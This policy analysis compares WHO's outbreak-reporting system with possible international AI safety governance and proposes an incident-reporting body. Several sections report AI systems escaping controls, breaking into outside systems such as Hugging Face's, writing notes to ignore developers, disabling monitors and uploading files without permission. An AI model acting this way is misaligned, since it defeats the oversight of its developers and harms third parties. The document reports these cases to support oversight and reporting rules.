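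Openness has not clearly improved either. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic project that scores major developers out of 100, gave them an average of 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the criteria and which companies they scored between the two editions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Still, if the 2023 and 2024 promises had a lasting effect, companies should have disclosed more, and they did not.

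### The initiatives of autumn 2026

Governments have responded to more capable models with further nonbinding texts. Four of them appeared in ten weeks.

| Initiative | Support | Main requests | Deadline | Monitoring or secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Mandatory tests before release, shared incident reports, exploring an international institution | None | None |
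| Paris Call, 9 November | 9 countries and 9 companies on a list published the next day | Common evaluations, published results, shutdown mechanisms, early warnings | None | None |
| UN risk management framework, 23 November | Proposal by Guterres | Shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight | Within a year | Oversight proposed, but no body named |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Proposal by Britain | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, beneficial use | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | None announced |

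Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, the leaders say companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They say governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also say UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

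That last request goes further than anything in the earlier agreements, although the signatories commit only to exploring it. The leaders also want testing to be mandatory, but a company's own protocol cannot bind its rivals, and the text does not commit any signatory to passing a law.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of signatory countries had risen to 21 a day after the launch. They included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, had not signed, and neither had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

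Unusually, companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on the list. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

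The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) makes some specific promises. It commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. This promise might be the easiest to hold the signatories to, because outsiders could check whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed.

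Other provisions are loosely worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows no outside testing today could argue that it is already complying. On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not promise to report anything by a deadline.

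The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access. The declaration does not include this requirement, which would be a real penalty for staying out, and a credible one if the European Union adopted it.

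Guterres made his proposal at a summit in Bridgetown that the UN hosted with the government of Barbados. He called on UN members to start talks on a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to finish the talks within a year.

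Of the four, only this one has a deadline for a finished text that applies to all UN members, but Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will have to decide whether to press governments to meet a date they have not accepted. There is at least political interest in AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) notes that 135 leaders raised it at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

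Britain's plan is the least developed. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposes four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

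Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The United States and China, which did not sign the other texts, both belong to the G20, so Britain will have to negotiate with them and may have to ask for less to get their signatures.

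At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States and China joined more than two dozen other governments in signing a nonbinding declaration on the risks of frontier AI. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that a Chinese vice-minister told the summit China was willing to contribute to an international mechanism on AI safety. The declaration called for little beyond research and further talks. The autumn 2026 texts call for more, which may be part of the reason fewer large powers have signed them.

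All four initiatives include incident reporting, so governments seem to agree that they need it. But none sets a deadline for reports, names who must receive them or defines what counts as serious. The IHR specify all three for outbreaks, and states still respond late. Britain's domestic plans are much stricter than its international proposal. A cybersecurity bill in the same announcement would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines.

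### Did voluntary commitments lead to law or replace it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a first draft of binding rules. The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, which made part of a voluntary promise mandatory. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

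The safety frameworks from Seoul have lasted longer. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks makers of the most capable models for such a framework. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. California, where much of the industry is based, can now penalize a company that promised a framework and failed to deliver it. Without the Seoul commitments, legislators would have had fewer working examples to copy, and companies could have argued more convincingly that the requirement was impossible to meet.

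But the commitments probably did not cause these laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first commitments. The commitments seem to have influenced what the laws require more than whether they passed. That influence is a drawback if the examples are poor. California's law largely lets each company set its own thresholds, so a framework that scores 8% on Stelling and colleagues' criteria might still satisfy much of the law.

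Critics argue that voluntary agreements displace law, because a government that has announced one can claim to have acted. The best example is Britain, where the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

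Waiting for an international agreement before legislating could be sensible. If Britain legislated alone, developers might release their models elsewhere first, and rules that match those of other countries would be cheaper to follow. The government has also had other reasons to wait, including its hope of attracting AI investment, so a bill might have been just as late without any summits. But waiting for 19 countries and two regional unions to agree lets any reluctant member delay British law as well.

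On present evidence, voluntary commitments have helped legislators who had already decided to act, but have also given others a reason to wait. Britain will be a test case in 2027. If the government introduces its AI bill soon after the G20 agrees a compact, it will look as though it was only waiting for the international agreement to come first. If the G20 fails to agree and the bill still does not appear, critics will have a much stronger case that voluntary commitments delay legislation.

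## How far does WHO's experience apply to AI?

WHO's record is a fairly good guide to how governments would treat an AI safety body once an AI incident had become visible to outsiders. It is a worse guide to incidents inside a company's laboratory, because an outbreak eventually fills hospitals, while a laboratory incident may leave no sign. The United States has already left WHO, and an AI body would probably find both the United States and China harder to work with than WHO has, because they compete much more over AI than over disease control.

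### What disease and AI have in common

In both public health and AI, whoever first learns of a danger may have reasons not to report it. A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism. A company that admits its model nearly escaped its limits may lose customers or face new rules, and its government may not want rivals to hear about the problem.

The harm also crosses borders. A way around a model's safeguards often works from any country where the model is available, so a government can't protect its citizens just by regulating companies on its own territory.

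An international body for health or AI depends on its strongest members, which supply much of its money and information and whose membership gives smaller countries a reason to take part. WHO has spent the past two years dealing with the loss of its largest member.

### The American withdrawal from WHO

President Donald Trump ordered US withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and the United States left on 22 January 2026. The US health department accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to adopt urgent reforms and lacking independence from its members' political influence (HHS, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). In July 2025 the United States had also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, mainly on sovereignty grounds.

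The United States had provided about 20% of WHO's operating budget, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. It left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO officials put the debt at $278 million, although Gulf News' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* gives about half that. WHO says the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays, but an American official quoted by Good Morning America denied any duty to do so. The Assembly can suspend members that don't pay, but this doesn't deter a country that has decided to leave.

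WHO had little spare money to cover the loss. For years, compulsory dues have supplied less than a quarter of its funds, and donors decide how it spends most of the rest. Ramakrishnan reports that in 2026 the committee overseeing WHO's emergency work complained of a "severe and persistent shortfall" in flexible money. The committee also noted that WHO had lost 23% of its emergency workforce and that donors had met only 58% of its emergency appeal in 2025. The American exit doesn't explain all of this, because other rich countries were also cutting aid.

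WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the early stages of a response, was also running low. In 2025 WHO released $29.4 million from it for 24 emergencies, about $1.2 million each, but the fund took in only $10.6 million. On 7 April 2026 it held $17.6 million. WHO received the first reports of the Ebola epidemic in Ituri four weeks later.

The withdrawal also affects what information the United States receives. The United States recalled everyone it had working with WHO and began replacing joint work with direct agreements with other countries, according to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026). Lawrence Gostin, the health lawyer who co-wrote the history of the IHR with Phelan, told reporters he doubted that the United States could reach such agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries. Many new viruses first appear in China, and he thought China was unlikely to sign.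 But the United States can still read WHO's public bulletins, since a body whose main product is public warnings has no good way to withhold them from a country that stops paying.

The American complaint about WHO's independence is partly justified, since WHO avoids offending the governments that fund it. But losing a fifth of its budget makes WHO more dependent on the members that remain. An AI body with the same kind of funding would face the same problem from its first year, because its largest potential donor is home to many of the companies the body would monitor.

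### The Pandemic Agreement still has no annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but as of early December 2026 governments still cannot sign it. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) describes this annex as critical for opening the agreement for signature.

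In May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. It allowed for a special session in late 2026 if they finished early, but people close to the talks thought that unlikely, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). A further round of talks ended in November without a deal. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments again promised to finish, this time by the May 2027 Assembly.

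The dispute is mainly about what countries that provide pathogens can demand. Under the African countries' proposal, each country or region would keep control of its own samples and genetic data. A manufacturer would get access only after signing a data agreement with that country or region and a contract with WHO to share benefits such as vaccines. The European Union's proposal also includes binding contracts, but differs on where the samples and data would be held and when a manufacturer's obligations would begin. Pakistan's delegate argued that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

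Poorer countries can hold out in these talks because they have something richer ones need. A new virus may emerge in any of them, and vaccine makers want samples and sequences quickly. Most governments have no frontier AI developer, so they have no models or test results to withhold, and their main source of influence is access to their markets. An AI agreement could therefore be quicker to negotiate, since fewer governments could block it, but most countries would also be less likely to get anything valuable from it.

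### Fewer parties to watch

In 2025 the IHR had 197 parties, and WHO assessed 472 events that might have mattered internationally. Far fewer organisations build frontier models. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and several of those are not at the frontier. A small staff could keep track of all the signatories, and a missing report from one of 20 companies is much easier to notice than one from a provincial health office.

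The concentration of the AI industry makes monitoring cheaper only if the main countries take part, which gives the United States and China something close to a veto over it. WHO can still learn about an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo without the United States as a member. An AI body without the United States would have little access to many of the most capable models, and without China it would miss most of the others. Neither country signed the calls for cooperation that other governments issued in autumn 2026.

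### Companies know before governments do

Information about an outbreak usually comes first from doctors and local officials, many of whom work for the state, whereas information about a frontier model comes first from the company that built it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which followed a workshop of experts, points out that nobody systematically collects or publishes data on what current systems can do. Companies keep much of this information confidential for commercial reasons. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report had no mechanism for using confidential company data or classified material.

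In one respect, AI incidents should be faster to report than disease outbreaks. Most of the delay in outbreaks comes before the national government knows, and a rural clinic may have neither a laboratory nor a reliable telephone line. A frontier developer has skilled staff and can record what its models do, so it could in principle discover an incident within hours, provided somebody was looking for it.

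A company that can report quickly may still choose not to, because it could lose business to a competitor that kept quiet. An international rule would normally bind the company's government, not the company, so the government would need a domestic law requiring the company to report. The industry would lobby over what that law said, as tobacco companies have done over smoking laws.

When a wealthy developer reports late, an AI body will have less reason to assume a lack of means than WHO has when a country reports late. WHO's experience with governments that are reluctant to report is therefore more useful for AI than its experience with laboratories and training.

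### Incidents that leave no outside trace

WHO can put pressure on a reluctant government because it often hears about outbreaks from sources other than that government. Patients arrive at hospitals, relatives talk to journalists, and travellers carry the disease abroad.

Suppose instead that a company is testing a new model on its own computers and the model disables the software that monitors it. Engineers notice, shut the model down and fix the fault. No customer sees anything, and no journalist has a reason to ask. Other developers may be about to make the same mistake, but they will not hear about this one unless the company or an employee discloses it.

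Ge's model of outbreak reporting gives a sense of how much this matters. In the earlier example, a weakly integrated country lost 0.1 by reporting an outbreak. If it hid the outbreak and WHO found out, it suffered that loss anyway, plus a loss of reputation, *ε*. Let *q* be the chance that WHO finds out. The country reports only if the expected loss of reputation is at least as large as what it expects to save by hiding:

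*qε* ≥ 0.1(1 − *q*)

| Chance of discovery, *q* | Loss of reputation needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 |

If the chance of discovery is 10%, the loss of reputation has to be almost as large as the full loss from a severe outbreak, which the model sets at 1. Few organisations could damage a government's or a company's reputation that badly by publishing a report. The authority to publish without consent probably made some governments more open about disease, but it would therefore do much less to encourage openness about incidents inside laboratories.

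AI incidents that occur after a model's release are more like outbreaks. Users can share what they see, security researchers can test the model themselves, and victims can complain. WHO's practice of gathering unofficial reports and asking the government to confirm them would transfer quite easily to these cases.

Governments can also withhold information. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy about model testing is reasonable, because results can reveal trade secrets or show people how to misuse a model. But outsiders can't judge how well the framework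 works if the government refuses to explain it. Even a government with good information about a model might not share it with an international body.

### Agreeing on what an incident is

Health officials broadly agree that an outbreak is more cases of a disease than they would expect in a given place and period. The IHR add a four-question test for deciding which events to report. Governments have no equivalent for AI, where people use "incident" for anything from a faked video to a model that copies itself onto another computer.

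The available counts show how broad the term is. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, cites an OECD monitor that recorded about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The monitor relies on news reports, so part of the increase reflects growing press interest in AI, and it would miss the laboratory incident described above.

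For now, this difference puts an AI body at a disadvantage, because it could not easily accuse anyone of failing to report an incident that nobody had defined. But it is one of the easier differences to reduce. Governments did something similar for health when they replaced the old list of diseases with the four-question test.

Some definitions in health are also unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators on the Pandemic Agreement's annex were still discussing the term "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft definition covered any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency, but governments had yet to decide whether to add a list of examples or exclude influenza. Scientists know what these pathogens are like, but the wording is difficult because it will determine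 which samples countries must share and which products companies must share in return. Governments and companies will probably argue over "AI incident" in the same way once the definition determines who has to report.

### Rivalry between the leading AI powers

Countries generally benefit when others control disease, but a government in an AI race may benefit when its rival runs into trouble. Pouget and colleagues consider AI more entangled in geopolitical tensions and national strategy than climate change is. The World Internet Conference report argues that "zero-sum" thinking is making countries less able and less willing to cooperate, and gives export controls as its main example. The problem is real, but the report is not a neutral judge of who caused it, because most of its writing team worked at Chinese institutions and China is the main target of American controls on AI chips.

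Ge's model can be stretched to cover rivalry, although Ge did not design it for AI. The term *α* measures how far other countries share the losses of the country that reports, and runs from 0 to 1. A rival that gains from those losses would have a negative *α*. With the same costs as in the earlier example and an *α* of −0.5, the formulas give:

*m* = 0.5/4 = 0.125 and *b* = 1.5/2 = 0.75

Here *m* is the help that other countries send and *b* is the severity of the restrictions they impose, which for AI could mean export controls or exclusion from a market. The reporting country scores −0.875 − 0.75 = −1.625, compared with −1.0 if it hides the problem. It loses 0.625 by being honest, about six times as much as the weakly integrated country did. The exact numbers mean little, but they show why openness that is only uncomfortable between trading partners could be much more harmful to the reporting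 country when the others are rivals.

Rivals can share an interest in preventing particular harms. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, since neither could gain from the disease. A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a pathogen would threaten both China and the United States, and so would a model that escaped its developer's control. WHO's experience should apply better to reports about these dangers than to reports that reveal how capable a country's best model is. The two kinds of report are hard to separate, though, because a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards also reveals some of what it can do.

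### Technology that changes faster than rules

Governments took 12 years to revise the IHR and bring the new text into force. Chatbots have been widely used for only about a third of that time, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An AI agreement that needed 12 years would take effect too late for the systems its drafters had in mind.

The IHR show one way to write rules that stay useful for longer. Nobody can list in advance the diseases that will emerge, so the 2005 text has countries assess an event by its effects, and it covered COVID-19 without amendment. Similarly, a rule about the effects of an AI incident should last longer than one that names a type of model or a test score. The speed of AI development is therefore a reason to copy the IHR's focus on effects, but not the older list of diseases or the slow treaty process.

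The IHR's deadlines would suit AI less well. Countries have three days to assess and report an outbreak, which is short compared with the weeks a virus usually needs to spread, but software can cross the world in minutes. If a model copied itself to computers abroad, a report made within three days could still come too late for other countries to contain it.

### What the climate panel and other bodies add

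WHO isn't the only possible comparison. Four other international bodies can do things that WHO can't, though each has limits of its own.

| Body | What it can do that WHO cannot | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Routinely inspect nuclear sites | Has no power to punish states and refers serious violations to the UN Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Begin a special inspection within 12 hours of giving notice | Also relies on the Security Council and its members for serious penalties |
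| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Have 195 governments approve a summary of the science line by line | Takes five to seven years to complete a cycle of reports |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Make binding rulings in disputes between members | Lost its working appeals body in 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments |

The IPCC is the best comparison for the scientific part of an AI body's work. Governments approve its summaries of climate science line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the science afterwards. WHO's experts only advise the Director-General when they judge an outbreak, and governments are free to disagree. Pouget and colleagues recommend a process like the IPCC's for AI at the United Nations, because governments that take part in the drafting are more likely to support the result. They also warn that this process can dilute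 the findings, and note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

The IPCC shows how requiring consensus can delay decisions. Its members have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish their next three main reports. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they narrowed the choice to four timetables, the fastest finishing in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Some governments want all three reports in time for a review of climate action in 2028, while others object to rushing the science to meet a political date.

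On 4 December the panel agreed a budget for 2027, which kept its work from stopping at the end of the year. It put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs one of the panel's working groups, called the official account of the outcome "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

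An assessment of AI on this schedule would be out of date before it appeared. If governments had begun one when ChatGPT came out, they would receive it between late 2027 and late 2029. Pouget and colleagues therefore propose a second, annual report on advanced AI, with independent scientists in charge. The International AI Safety Report already serves much of this purpose. But neither kind of report could provide what WHO offers in an emergency, a confidential channel for governments and an official who can raise the alarm within days.

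### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The IAEA comparison deals more directly with hidden incidents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have suggested the agency as a model for AI. Its inspectors can check a nuclear site without waiting for a visible accident, and an AI body would need to do the same in laboratories. Some proposals would have inspectors track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. But chips are a less reliable guide than uranium, because the same chips can run a harmless service or train a dangerous model.

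Inspectors have still needed other sources of information. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and the negotiations that followed led to a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

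The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had similar trouble with powerful states. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW did not open an official investigation into Russia. Both the United States and China have vetoes in the Security Council, so an AI body that relied on the Council for penalties could not expect any against either country.

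Wasil still sees value in these bodies because they give governments evidence from a source that many of them trust. That is more than WHO can offer when a state refuses to admit its experts. But governments created the IAEA after the atomic bombs of 1945 had left little doubt about the danger, and they have no similar agreement about the dangers of AI. Nuclear inspectors can also check compliance with a clear rule that most countries may not build nuclear weapons, while no treaty yet specifies which AI models a country may not build.

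The IAEA also has the most power over countries without nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, those countries must open all their nuclear material to inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. An AI inspectorate could not make the same exception for the strongest states, because most frontier models are built in the United States and China.

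## How should an AI safety body be designed?

An AI safety body should focus on learning of serious incidents within a day or two and on showing the public which governments answer its questions. WHO has done best where a duty was precise and outsiders could see whether states met it. But an international body can't order companies to report incidents, so national law has to require that first.

### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

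Two laws already require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and a third will soon do so.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
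| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, under a law similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The reporting period in these laws starts when the company learns of the incident, whereas the 24-hour limit in the International Health Regulations (IHR) starts only after officials have assessed an outbreak. Legislators have therefore already avoided one weakness of WHO's rules, but the new laws don't cover many of the incidents other developers would want to hear about.

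In July 2026, models under internal evaluation at OpenAI escaped their controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the models were its own. The company has called this its most severe event of the kind, but California said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

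Three of the four categories in California's definition of a reportable incident apply only after harm has happened, such as when a loss of control causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The International Health Regulations, by contrast, require states to report events that *may* become an international emergency.

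The European code has a similar gap. Its deadlines did not cover an incident involving a German wiki, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). A company can still report voluntarily, and OpenAI filed one report that the AI Act may not have required, according to a post on a training firm's blog (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

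OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Stricter rules would bind its competitors too, so the request is partly self-interested. But independent experts want something similar. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

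None of these laws requires the office that receives a report to tell an international body, so an agreement would have to add that requirement.

### A short definition that includes near misses

Governments need a common definition before they can accuse anyone of failing to report. A workable one could require a report when any of these things happens:

- A frontier model uses a computer, account or network that it had no permission to use.
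- A frontier model disables, evades or deceives the systems that monitor it.
- Somebody steals a frontier model's weights.
- A frontier model contributes to a death, a serious injury or major damage.

Only the last of these requires harm to have occurred. Like the IHR's four questions, the list describes what happened. It doesn't depend on the type of model or its test scores, so it should stay useful for a fairly long time.

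The definition would be clear for some recent cases and unclear for others. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' messages, which would probably count as evading control. In another, a model in training invented missing historical data, which is bad behaviour but would not count unless the model was trying to fool its monitors. Models also uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether they had permission.

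A broad definition would produce many minor reports. If 20 developers each filed 50 a year, the body would receive 1,000, or about four every working day. WHO assessed fewer than half that many events in 2025, with a much larger staff. A one-page form for minor cases would help, but somebody would still have to read every report to find any important ones.

A more basic objection is that governments may never agree on definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks that still had no settled definition of an incident four years later. The body could avoid some of that delay by adopting a provisional list of reportable incidents and revising it every year. Each revision would bind members unless they objected, as WHO's regulations do.

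### Starting the clock at discovery

A developer should send a first notice to its national authority within 24 hours of discovering an event, and the authority should forward it within another 24. The first 24 hours would start when an employee first recognises the event, not when an internal investigation ends. The notice would need only the type of event, when it began, when the company found it, and whether it is still going on. Details could follow within two weeks.

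This is faster than companies now promise. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in September, it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases involving other companies can take longer. But publication needs more care than a confidential notice, so the two deadlines are not directly comparable.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery rewards a company for not looking for incidents. A developer with poor monitoring could find an incident after six months and still report on time. The notice should therefore give the date the incident began as well as the date the company discovered it. The earliest of OpenAI's six incidents happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the company disclosed it. Without both dates, an outsider can't tell how long the company took to notice the problem and how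 long it then took to disclose it.

Early notices will also contain mistakes. The body should let companies correct or withdraw a notice without penalty, or lawyers will hold each one back until they are sure everything in it is correct.

### Accepting reports from anyone

WHO learns of more than half of confirmed events from sources other than governments, so an AI body should accept reports from companies, researchers, employees and victims. Outside researchers are already reporting possible incidents. In September 2026, the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had not confirmed this.

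Victims are not always a reliable source of information about AI incidents. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had escaped their test environments. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. If a model can enter a company's systems undetected, the developer's staff may be the only people who know.

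Employees therefore matter more in AI safety than in disease surveillance. California's law protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number who qualify. An international body could keep an employee's name secret, but only a national law could stop the employer from firing them. A treaty or code could call for members to pass such a law, and outsiders could easily check whether they had.

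Open reporting invites mistaken and malicious reports. A dismissed engineer may exaggerate, and a competitor may pass on a rumour. WHO asks the government concerned to confirm or deny a report before acting on it, which is a reasonable safeguard as long as there is a consequence for not replying.

### Publishing without consent

If a government does not answer a question from the AI safety body within 72 hours, the body should automatically publish the fact that it asked. WHO has a narrower power of this kind but has usually waited for governments to agree before using it. With an automatic rule, the head of the AI body would not have to decide each time whether to offend a powerful member.

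The body should publish that an incident occurred, which developer was involved, and whether the danger continues. It should leave out how the model got past its safeguards, since that could help others do the same. Sometimes even disclosing that an incident occurred will be risky, for example when a weakness in widely used software has no fix yet. In those cases, a small technical panel could grant one short delay and publish its reasons afterwards.

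The power to publish without consent will put some governments off joining, and those that do join may tell the body less. It also does little about incidents that nobody outside the company knows of, since Ge's model showed that a threat to publish works only if the body is likely to find out. Governments are more likely to remove this power in negotiations than any other on this list. A fallback would be to publish only the number of questions each state has left unanswered.

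### Rewarding early reports and planning for alarms

Countries that report outbreaks often suffer for it, and companies that report incidents may too. One remedy comes from aviation in the United States, where a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. National AI regulators could similarly promise not to fine a company on the basis of a prompt report. The body could also offer help, such as experts to assist with an investigation and early access to lessons from other companies' incidents.

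A careless developer could report often and change nothing, so protection should cover honest reporting but not reckless conduct. People who suffer harm should keep their right to sue. Even so, regulators would sometimes have to punish a company only lightly after an embarrassing failure, and the public may not like it.

Early reporters also need some assurance about what happens when the body raises an alarm. To avoid provoking the kind of restrictions that followed WHO's declarations, an AI body could attach responses to each level of alarm in advance. One possible scale is:

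| Level | Typical event | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A model evades a control but does no damage | Other developers check for the same weakness and reply within a week |
| Warning | Several developers have the weakness, or a model damages outside systems | Developers suspend the affected use until they fix it |
| Emergency | A model is spreading or causing serious harm | Developers shut down affected systems; governments publish reasons and an end date for any wider ban |

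Agreed responses would make governments' reactions more predictable, but they would also make it harder to issue a warning. If a warning means that several companies lose a week of business, those companies will lobby against it, and the official in charge may wait for more evidence than is wise. WHO's emergency committee hesitated over COVID-19 in January 2020 even though its advice was not binding.

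### Few duties and public scores

Parties to the tobacco treaty did better on duties that were easy to measure, so an AI agreement should start with a few duties that an outsider can check. A government should name an office that answers at any hour and require its developers to report. It should also forward each notice and answer the body's questions within 24 hours.

Each year the body should publish how many questions each state received and how quickly it replied. The Pan American Health Organization already publishes part of this for outbreaks, so this is technically feasible. A government could game the measure by quickly sending an empty reply, so the body could count a reply as complete only if it contains the four facts in the first notice.

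A state's reporting record is easy to measure but may not be what matters most, since a state could report perfectly while its companies train models without adequate safeguards. Still, a new body that began by grading safeguards would spend its first years arguing about the grades.

Scores by country would also be lopsided, since nearly all the questions would go to the United States and China. The body should publish figures for each developer as well, so that a customer in Brazil or Germany could compare two suppliers.

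### Contracts with companies

An AI body could follow WHO's influenza framework by signing contracts directly with developers, so that it would receive some information even if a government refused to forward it.

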